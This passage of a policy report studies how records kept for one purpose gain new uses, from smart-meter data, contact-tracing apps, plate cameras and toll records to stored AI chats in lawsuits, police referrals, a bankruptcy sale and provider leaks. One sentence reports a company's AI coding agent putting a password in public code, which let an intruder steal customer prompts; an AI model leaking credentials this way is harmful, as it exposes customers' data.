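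The definition of a suspicious home widened over time. According to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025), the threshold was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 and then fell steadily to 2,800, about three times what an average American household uses. The utility's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such use.

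One customer, Alfonso Nguyen, says on EFF's page about the lawsuit, *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, that sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. He says one deputy pushed his wheelchair aside to search the house without a warrant. On the second visit, by his account, they told him his home used too much electricity and accused him of growing marijuana, which he denies ever doing. The plaintiffs also alleged that the city had fined property owners nearly $100 million in two years, with more than 85% of that amount imposed on owners of Asian descent, and that a police official had removed non-Asian names from one of the utility's lists.

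California law already prohibited utilities from disclosing customers' usage data, with narrow exceptions. The police and the utility relied on the exception for "ongoing investigations". According to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), the utility drafted a request form for the police with the claim of an ongoing investigation already printed on it, and police then submitted requests for whole zip codes at regular intervals.

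The court ruled that routinely searching everyone's data in the hope of finding a crime is not an investigation. It ordered the utility to stop giving the police names, addresses and usage figures by zip code unless there is an investigation. Because the residents lost their claim under the state constitution, California's legislature could allow the practice again by amending the statute. They also lost their claims against the city and its police chief, so the order binds the utility but not the police, who had repeatedly requested the data.

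### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so that health officials could warn people who had met an infected person. The records stayed on each phone until the owner tested positive and uploaded them. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore police can access Covid-19 contact-tracing data* (2021), the privacy statement promised that the data would "only be used for Covid-19 contact tracing".

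The promise did not change the law. On January 4, 2021, a junior minister told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether's. Tan (2021) disclosed this in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* only because a member asked. Police had already requested the data for a murder in May 2020, but reportedly got nothing useful because the suspect hadn't installed the app.

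By then the system was hard to avoid. MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data Under* reports that more than 70% of residents were using the app or a separate token by December 21, 2020. It suggests that some had joined because the government planned to require one or the other in public places. The government office responsible admitted that it had been wrong not to mention that police could access the data.

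The government then proposed a law to allow some police use. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* argued that denying police the data completely would not be in the public interest when someone had committed a serious crime. Parliament passed the law in February 2021, less than a month after the admission, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). Police may use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape, kidnapping and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. An official who breaks the rule faces a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The South China Morning Post notes that the government must return to parliament to add any other use.

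Some members preferred Australia's approach, which made it a crime to use contact-tracing app data for ordinary policing. The minister replied, in Tan's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill Wrap-Up Speech*, that every country is different and that Singapore's safety came from its choices about law enforcement. The opposition leader, Pritam Singh, saw no dishonesty in what had happened but called the government's admission "belated", according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*.

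The authorities seem to have followed the law. In *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal*, Shanmugam says that police did not use the data again after the 2020 murder case for any offence, serious or not. The government had also promised to delete personal data once it shut the system down. It did so in 2023, except for the records from the murder case, which the police kept.

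Within a month, Singapore moved from function creep to an open decision about police access. Until January 2021, the public and the police understood the app differently, and officials could give the police its data without breaking a rule. After February, people who disliked police access at least knew about it and could see its limits. But those who had joined because of the original promise had already used the app for months and couldn't undo that.

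### Licence-plate cameras and immigration searches

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras to police departments, towns, businesses and schools. Each camera photographs passing cars, reads their licence plates and uploads the plate, time and place to a cloud server. Towns bought the cameras mainly to find stolen cars and solve crimes. In 2025 and 2026, police also used them to find people for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

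Police came to use Flock's license plate cameras for immigration searches through a sharing feature, which lets a department search its own cameras and those of any other department in the country that has opted in. The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* explains that Flock keeps an audit log showing each department who has searched its network. Activists obtained such a log through a public records request, and 404 Media journalists found immigration searches in it. At least five Texas agencies had run at least 180 of them, according to The Barbed Wire.

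A town's cameras could be used for immigration enforcement without the town knowing. *Immigration searches were conducted on Twin Falls Flock network* (Termite, 2026) reports that cameras in Twin Falls, Idaho, were included in a nationwide search that the Indiana State Police ran at 1:42 p.m. on May 3, 2026, giving the reason as "Immigration (civil/administrative)". In Washington State, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* found that at least eight agencies had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025, and that the Border Patrol had searched the networks of ten more departments that had not explicitly given it access.

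Formal bans have not reliably kept license plate data from being used for immigration enforcement. Illinois forbids police to share the data for that purpose, and Flock's policies also forbade it, but Reason reports that local officers informally ran searches for federal agents anyway. In August 2025 Flock paused its work with federal agencies, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that campaigns against the cameras. The pause closed off direct access, but an ICE agent could still ask a local officer to run a search. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports that ICE has cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions.

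Some of the officers running these searches have little to do with either immigration or stolen cars. Florida's wildlife police ran 38 immigration searches through thousands of camera networks in January 2026, according to Ban the Cams' *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026). Ban the Cams is a campaign site, but it cites public records. Police have also searched school cameras. Reader Supported News' *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* describes audit logs from Texas school districts and reports that several police leaders acknowledged running the searches to help the Department of Homeland Security.

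A camera can compare every plate it reads with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles, so officers may not need to search for them. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that agencies across the country use a list that targets immigrants for ICE. Officers don't have to type a reason for each car checked this way, so an audit of typed searches would presumably miss these matches.

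Residents who accepted cameras to catch car thieves had not agreed to a national tool for finding immigrants, and in most towns no one asked them. Supporters can fairly reply that immigration enforcement is lawful and that police forces have always helped one another. But when residents found out, some objected successfully. Twin Falls changed its agreements a month after the search from Indiana. Austin's city manager withdrew a vote to renew the contract, and Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) describes other cities that have dropped the cameras.

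A short retention window made little difference. Flock deletes images after 30 days by default, which limits how far back anyone can trace a driver, but officers can still search recent images to find out where a car is this week.

### Germany's motorway tolls

Germany charges trucks a toll for each stretch of motorway they drive. The operator, Toll Collect, records the route, time, place and licence plate, and inspectors can also record the driver's name and a photo of the truck. Together, these records could show where most large trucks in the country have been.

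The original law allowed the data to be used only for the toll. In August 2003, someone stole a truck fitted with a Toll Collect device. Before drivers had paid any tolls, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of the truck's data. The judge interpreted the restriction in light of the criminal procedure code and concluded that it allowed an exception.

Parliament closed the gap in 2004, after the federal data protection commissioner suggested a clarification. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), quotes the new sentence. The sentence prohibits passing on, using or seizing the data under any other law, so a prosecutor could no longer argue that the toll law did not address criminal cases.

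A harder test of the ban came in 2005, when a truck driver used his vehicle to kill someone and prosecutors could not use the toll data. The research service considered whether the state's duty to prosecute crime overrode the ban. It thought the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a killing, but saw no sign that this was such a case. It still suggested that parliament consider exceptions like those in general data protection law.

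An interior minister then planned a law to lift the ban. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* objected that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the ban was in place. State justice ministers debated the same idea in 2017. According to FDP's *Mautdaten* (2017), a statement from the liberal party, the ministers' chairman, Herbert Mertin, recalled that politicians had sworn the data would be used only for billing.

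The bar on searching toll records hindered police. Between 2008 and 2013, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. Investigators instead had to set up their own plate readers along the routes where shots had been fired, and they eventually caught him. This meant collecting new data on many innocent drivers, but only for a limited time and to investigate one known series of crimes.

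The bar on using toll data for other purposes was relaxed for a more routine reason, to enforce limits on cabotage. Cabotage is the transport of goods within a country by a foreign haulier, and EU law limits it to protect local firms. In May 2021 a parliamentary committee backed an exception that would let Germany's federal freight office use toll data to check suspected violations. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) limited the exception to records of a truck's first toll section after entering Germany and its last before leaving, and set an end date of December 31, 2025. It also allowed toll data to be used for traffic management.

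According to *Bundesfernstraßenmautgesetz* (2021), an article on datensicherheit.de, the data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, objected that using toll data for surveillance had nothing to do with its original purpose. The governing parties answered that the freight office could hardly check border crossings without the data and that cheating hurt honest companies. The lobbying register entry *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the hauliers' association BGL was lobbying to open toll data for cabotage checks. This suggests that either the exception had lapsed or hauliers found it too narrow.

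A killing and a series of shootings had not been enough to open the toll data to new uses, but an organised industry with a modest request came much closer to doing so. The 2021 change was public, narrow and temporary, so it doesn't meet Koops's definition of creep. Toll Collect still tells drivers on its *Data protection* page that all data are used only for billing, but the rules lawmakers have written are more complicated.

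### Aviation safety reports

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 so that pilots everywhere could learn from such mistakes. But pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to the database. An FAA rule also bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they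 concern accidents or crimes.

The FAA can still act on a violation it learns of from another source. At first it waived the penalty for almost any pilot who had filed a report with NASA, but since 1979 the waiver has excluded deliberate violations, among others, and pilots must file within ten days to qualify. Pilots have nevertheless kept reporting. NASA has received well over a million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

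Automatic flight data has similar protection. Airlines routinely analyse recordings of ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as landing too fast. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA doesn't use data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Typically only a "gatekeeper", often a member of the pilots' union, can connect a flight with its crew. An analyst can therefore see that landings at one airport are getting faster without learning who flew them.

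These arrangements depend on trust and sometimes break down. In 2008 American Airlines and its pilots' union let a shared reporting programme lapse in a dispute over discipline. The same year, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to shield such reports from families who were suing over a crash. In New Zealand, courts let police obtain the cockpit recording from a fatal 1995 crash for a manslaughter case against the captain. Parliament restricted such uses in 1999, and a jury acquitted the captain in 2001.

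Aviation regulators have a practical reason for restraint, because pilots who expect punishment stop reporting. An AI service's telemetry keeps arriving whether or not customers trust the provider, so a provider that breaks a promise may not notice any loss until customers leave. Records that staff choose to create, such as a report that an internal AI agent behaved strangely, are more like pilots' reports.

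### Exposure notification without a central list

In May 2020, Apple and Google released a different kind of contact-tracing system, one that never created a central list of who had met whom. Each phone generated a new random key every day and used it to make short codes that changed every 10 to 20 minutes. It broadcast these codes by Bluetooth, and nearby phones stored the ones they received for 14 days.

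Someone who tests positive can choose to upload their daily keys. Every other phone downloads those keys, works out the codes they would have produced, and warns its owner if it has received any of them. The matching happens on the phone, so the server holds keys from infected people but no record of their contacts.

With decentralized contact tracing, a prosecutor who seized the whole server would get a list of random numbers. This protection is much stronger than Singapore's promise to limit how its contact-tracing data would be used, and it doesn't depend on who is in government. Germany and Britain both abandoned plans for central systems in 2020 and adopted the decentralized design.

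As a result, health officials couldn't see where infections were spreading or phone the people at risk, and had to rely on users to act on a warning. The system was still useful, and the app for England and Wales sent about 1.7 million warnings in its first three months.

Protecting users' privacy took further work after the system's release. In 2021 the security company AppCensus found that Android phones were writing the system's codes to a general system log, which some preinstalled apps could read. Google released a fix. The same year, Apple and Google blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have uploaded infected users' histories of visits to pubs and other venues, and the companies' terms forbade collecting location data in that way. Even people who welcome that result may dislike two private firms enforcing the limit against an elected government.

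Another German app, Luca, shows why encrypting data protects it less than not holding it at all. Luca recorded visits to restaurants and events in encrypted form, and unlocking an entry required both the venue and the health office. The law forbade any use except tracing infections. After a man died following a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, police asked the health office for help, the restaurant released its data, and investigators contacted 21 guests. The encryption had worked as designed, but the restaurant and the health office had agreed to unlock the data for a forbidden purpose. Prosecutors later apologised.

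### What the seven cases can and can't prove

These cases can't show how often creep occurs. People learned of the changes in use through a leak, a lawsuit, a question in parliament and public records requests, and scholars and journalists then wrote about them because something had gone wrong. A database that has served one purpose for 30 years attracts no lawsuit and few papers, so the cases overrepresent creep. Any collection of secondary uses of AI chats has the same bias. But some creep may also have gone undiscovered, which would lead to an underestimate, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

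The cases are better evidence of how monitoring records gained new uses. In Singapore and Sacramento, officials relied on a general police power or a vaguely worded exception that was already law, and they did not ask the public. With the plate cameras, a local administrator had switched on a setting that allowed the new use. A crisis mattered in the NSA case but hardly at all in Sacramento, where the search became routine because it required few resources and nobody stopped it.

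Some of the evidence also comes from interested parties. EFF represented the people who sued in Sacramento, and several reports on plate cameras come from groups that want to remove them. The searches are fairly well documented because they appear in police departments' own logs. The benefits are harder to judge because only the NSA programme has an official published count of what the records added, and EFF gives no figure for how many of Sacramento's 33,000 tips led to a cannabis grower.

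### How each restraint performed

| Restraint | Where it worked | Where it failed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on other uses | German tolls after 2004; Singapore after 2021 | German tolls in 2003; Sacramento; Illinois plate searches; Luca |
| Expiry date | NSA authority in 2015 and 2020; Singapore's deletion of data | Earlier renewals of the NSA's authority |
| Access audit | Exposed plate searches after the fact | Rarely stopped a search; reasons often vague or missing |
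| Separate stores | NASA's aviation reports | Plate networks joined by sharing; phone records after 2015 |
| No central data | Exposure notification | Codes leaked into Android's system log |

*Use bans*

The wording of a restriction greatly affected whether it worked. Germany's first ban, passed in 2002, stated what the data were for, and a court found a way around it the following year. The second ban explicitly prohibited the likely workaround, seizing the data under another law. TraceTogether's privacy statement resembled the first German ban and failed for much the same reason. A company's promise to use logs "only for safety" has a similar weakness, because it can't override a court order or a statute that lets police demand the records.

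A ban also works only if someone has the means and motive to enforce it. California law had forbidden the Sacramento searches all along, but they continued until residents sued. The utility and the police were content with the arrangement, and most customers couldn't have known about it. Illinois also had a ban, but it didn't apply to police outside the state.

*Expiry dates*

An expiry date forces a decision, and creep otherwise happens without one. Congress renewed Section 215 several times before 2013 while the public, and probably many members, did not know that the NSA was using it to collect everyone's phone records. At the first deadline after Snowden's leak, Congress passed a new law. By the next deadline, the programme had stopped and the board had published its poor results. An expiry date therefore works much better if a public report on actual use is due first.

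*Access audits*

The immigration searches can be described in detail only because Flock keeps an audit log. Towns could use it to see who had searched their cameras, and several acted on what they found. But the log reveals a search only after it has happened, and only if someone reads the entry. The privacy group S.T.O.P. found that New York officers had entered vague or missing reasons for searches, some of which appeared to be for immigration enforcement. A log that lets officers enter "investigation" as a reason has the same weakness as Sacramento's printed form.

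Audits could be stronger if they took place before a search ran. A system might require a case number, check it against the police department's records, and refuse the search without a match. That would have blocked some of the plate searches, though not those in which an officer had opened a genuine case on ICE's behalf.

*Separate stores*

Keeping data with a different organisation limited new uses most when that organisation had its own reasons to refuse them. NASA wants pilots to keep reporting, and it gains nothing when the FAA punishes a pilot. The Sacramento utility was formally separate from the police, but it designed their request form and ran their searches. Moving phone records from the NSA back to the companies in 2015 ended bulk collection, but the agency received more than a billion records over the next three full years.

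Separation also fails if record holders link their data for convenience. Each police department holds its own Flock license plate images, but one nationwide search can reach thousands of departments that have turned on sharing. The EU Court of Justice's demand for "watertight" separation of stored network addresses deals with this risk, but no comparable rule protects American plate data as a whole.

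*Technical impossibility*

The most reliable restraint was not having the data. Apple and Google had no list of contacts for a later minister, judge or police chief to obtain. This was also the only restraint that required giving up something useful from the start, because health officials could never obtain a map of infections.

Keeping records on each person's device suits some tasks much better than others. Exposure notification only had to tell people about their own contacts, which a phone can work out alone. Detecting 40 linked accounts requires a person or program to compare records from many customers. An AI provider could still choose not to keep the full text of prompts, or could destroy, after a fixed time, the key that links a log entry to a person. It would have to accept, as Germany's police did, that some investigations will be slower and a few may fail.

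## What has happened to stored AI conversations

AI conversations are a much newer kind of record than phone bills or toll records, but they have already turned up in a copyright lawsuit, a murder investigation, a bankruptcy sale and several thefts. Companies sometimes had the text because of safety monitoring, but more often they had kept it to run their products or for other reasons unrelated to safety.

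### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission and that the models could reproduce them word for word. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for copied articles. Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered even temporary chats and paying customers' API outputs, which OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days.

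OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out whose data it had to keep:

| Service | When OpenAI normally deletes the text | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Within 30 days of the user deleting a chat | Yes |
| API without ZDR | After 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Within 30 days of deletion; the customer decides how long to keep chats | No |
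| API with ZDR | It never stores the text | No |

OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed. It put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that Wang approved on October 9. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* adds that OpenAI also had to keep saving the outputs of accounts the Times had flagged.

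If Dana had sent her prompt through OpenAI's API in June 2025 without ZDR, OpenAI would have had to keep Larkfield's source code and the two patients' names past the usual 30 days, although neither had anything to do with newspapers. The October agreement would have let OpenAI delete the prompt because Larkfield is in Ireland, but an American company's prompt from the same day would have stayed in storage.

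The newspapers also wanted to read conversations. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), but it wanted to hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' work. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She found that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already restricted the use of the logs, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. In December, she refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, and wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

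OpenAI's plan would have exposed far fewer strangers' conversations. But the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI's search, and they couldn't have worked out how often ChatGPT copies articles without also seeing the conversations in which it didn't. The protective order reduces the risk of publication. Removing names is a weaker safeguard, because someone who describes a divorce, a rare illness and a small town may still be recognisable.

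In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off ruling on the plaintiffs' request to penalise OpenAI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November, according to the nonprofit Authors Alliance.

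Data kept for safety monitoring mattered much more to the preservation order than to the production orders. OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts for 30 days, largely to monitor abuse, and the court ordered it to keep them indefinitely. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A court can therefore require a company to keep data longer than its published retention period.

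OpenAI said in November 2025 that the 20 million conversations were consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so they predated the preservation order. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, so the sample would be at most about one in a thousand. ChatGPT stores conversations so that people can return to them, and the newspapers could have requested these even if OpenAI had never checked any of them for misuse.

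### Police referrals and Tumbler Ridge

In August 2025, OpenAI described its procedure for contacting the police. When its software detects a user who seems to be planning to hurt others, it sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may tell the police. OpenAI said at the time that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

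On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people at home and at a school, then died by suicide. The Wall Street Journal reported ten days later that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed the case, and some had wanted to alert Canadian police. The company decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk, and contacted the police only after the shooting.

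David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI appeared to have had a chance to prevent the killings. Critics struggled to accept that OpenAI could consider someone dangerous enough to ban but not to report. The ban achieved little because the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released the attacker's name.

A report to police in June might have led them to visit the attacker's home again and look more closely at the guns, or it might have changed nothing. They had already visited several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. But with a report, police could at least have combined OpenAI's information with their own, which OpenAI couldn't do.

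Later in February OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules and would no longer expect a conversation to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before making a referral. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised to consult mental health and behavioural experts, set up a direct contact with Canadian police and get better at catching banned users who return. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

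Privacy advocates had raised the opposite objection in August 2025, when OpenAI described its procedure. They said that people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a doctor, and that Altman had recently argued for giving such conversations similar legal protection. OpenAI has also defended its caution by pointing out that officers who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and the family. Sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis can cause much worse harm than distress.

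The scale of use supports the privacy advocates' case. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 wrote something in a given week that a cautious reviewer might take for a plan, the company would have 8,000 people a week to consider reporting, and many of them would be writing thrillers or venting about a boss. A lower threshold for reporting also means staff read more conversations.

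Both complaints can be true, because a company can miss the one dangerous user and still report many harmless ones. OpenAI could make the trade-off easier to judge by publishing how many people it refers to the police and how many of those cases the police consider serious.

ChatGPT saves chats by default, so OpenAI could find the attacker's conversations without a special safety archive. Safety monitoring led to the flag, the ban and the staff's discussion, and is probably also why OpenAI still had information to give the police eight months after closing the account.

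### The sale of Character.AI

When Character.AI, which let people talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, its users' conversations were among the assets it could sell. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion, and it had since faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

American bankruptcy law gives personal data some protection. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids transferring personal information can sell it only if the sale fits the policy, or after a court has reviewed the sale and appointed an ombudsman to advise on privacy. Many companies avoid this restriction by stating in their policies that data may pass to a buyer in a merger or bankruptcy, a clause users accept when they sign up, usually without reading it.

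Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. People told the platform's AI companions about loneliness, sex and thoughts of suicide, and a buyer might want that material for purposes the original company never mentioned. The argument for a transfer is that the companions can't continue without the old conversations, and many users would be upset to lose them.

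In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced that the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

That exception is valuable, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and got past the company's age checks could still have years of chats included in the sale. Stricter checks would find more of these users, but the company would have to collect more information about everyone.

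Users can protect themselves by deleting their data before a sale, though most people don't. After the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, only about 1.9 million customers, roughly 15%, asked it to delete their data, even though the bankruptcy was front-page news and several attorneys general had urged people to do so.

The exposure at Character.AI came from data kept for the product itself. A companion chatbot is much less useful if it forgets earlier conversations, so the company would have stored the chats even if it had never monitored them for safety.

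### Bait prompts and stolen data

Customers usually can't tell whether a provider has leaked their prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, describes testing for leaks by sending about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained planted secrets, including a unique web link and fake keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt.

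The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders stole data from three companies that run AI models for customers, and that none of the three knew until researchers told them. The researchers had sent prompts between July and November 2026. In the largest breach, an intruder took every request they sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the provider rejected before a model ran, so the intruder must have been copying requests as they arrived. In some cases, someone was testing the stolen keys and searching the account for more secrets within hours.

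Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag, which didn't protect them because the thief copied live traffic and didn't need a stored copy. Still, a 30-day log would give an intruder the previous month's requests in addition to those that pass through during the break-in.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

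Monitoring itself seems to have caused the exposure at one company. A Chinese lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. Dragos's report didn't name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had copied links from some requests into security logs and automatically opened some of them. The company has switched off the system on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links. It says it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

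Security teams have good reason to check links, since they can lead to malicious software. But a private link can work like a password, so a log of links is more sensitive than it looks. The researchers also saw one secret link appear in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after they sent the prompt. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a log containing only the full link could also explain it.

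Some thefts involved text that companies had stored for ordinary business reasons. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Together AI, which runs models for other businesses, collected samples of customers' prompts, mainly on four days in June and July, to test software rather than to catch misuse. One of the company's AI coding agents put a password for the collection in public code, and an intruder downloaded the samples, including five of the researchers' fake credentials.

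In a separate break-in at NEAR AI in November, an intruder took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) adds that the intruder could have watched live requests on one server, even those in the company's confidential mode, and that logs exposed two customers' API keys. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that another host, Fireworks AI, disclosed its second security incident the same month. The incident exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in the note-taking app Notion.

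OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI providers, dropped three providers in response to the Dragos findings. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that it also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (a provider's connection points for particular models), some only as a precaution, and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter is adapting the bait test for regular use.

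The Dragos test probably undercounts theft because it detects thieves only when they try a stolen key or open a link. It would miss someone who only read a prompt about a merger. It also can't measure how often real customers' prompts leaked, although the intruders almost certainly copied some along with the bait.

### Training on chats under new terms

Companies can also find new uses for the conversations they store. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train its models on the chats of consumers who allowed it, including those on paid personal plans. Existing users had to choose by October 8. The pop-up asking for permission had it switched on by default, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to the training. The change did not apply to business customers or the API.

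Anthropic would also store the chats of users who agreed for up to five years, while the existing 30-day period continued for those who refused. The new terms covered new conversations and any old ones that a user resumed, so asking one more question in a chat from 2024 could add the entire conversation to the training data. Users can later withdraw their agreement, but Anthropic can't remove their chats from a model it has already trained.

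Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons, saying the chats would help it build better systems for detecting harmful content. It also wanted better models, a commercial aim that alone would presumably have made the five-year archive worth building. Safety therefore helped to justify the longer retention but probably didn't cause it. The company announced the change and let people choose, so this is closer to an open decision than to function creep, though the preset switch makes the choice less meaningful.

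### Whether people ask different questions when watched

The best measurements of how surveillance changes people's questions predate chatbots. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. After Snowden's leak in June 2013, visits fell by 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison, and the longer-term trend also turned downward. Reading these articles is legal, and most of the people who stopped were presumably students, journalists or curious readers.

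In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker used Google search data from 11 countries for the same period. They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskier terms fell, but only by a few percent. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive subjects.

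Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that the public's interest in privacy rose only briefly and that people hardly changed how they protected themselves online. The two studies' findings are compatible, since someone can avoid an article about car bombs without installing privacy software. Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so other news could account for part of the change.

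An experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014), *It's only a computer*, comes closer to AI services. Participants answered personal questions from an animated on-screen interviewer. Some believed a computer controlled it, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and showed sadness more openly. This suggests that people may tell a chatbot less if they expect employees to read the conversation, and that they may mind a classifier less than a human reviewer.

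The effect on AI services could be larger than the one on Wikipedia, because a conversation reveals more than a page view and is usually attached to a named account. It could also be smaller, because the studies of 2013 measured reactions to a global scandal about government spying, while providers disclose their safety checks in terms that most people never read. ChatGPT grew from roughly 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 to 800 million in October, a period that included the preservation order. The order didn't scare people away in large numbers, but the total doesn't reveal whether they stopped asking about abortion, debt or drug use.

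Some of this caution is intended, because providers want to deter would-be poisoners. But if questions about poisons fall, the people who stopped asking might include a few would-be poisoners along with many worried parents. To measure how much monitoring discourages questions, a provider could show one randomly chosen group of users a more prominent notice about human review, then compare how often that group and other users ask about health, law and other sensitive subjects. The comparison would need only counts by subject, which software can produce without anyone reading a conversation.

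## Detecting misuse while limiting who sees the logs

If a provider has no readable text, a court, buyer or thief can't get any from it, but the provider also struggles to recognise an attack spread over several weeks. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a system in which software scans customers' stored prompts but the provider's staff can't read them.

### From 30-day retention to customer-held logs

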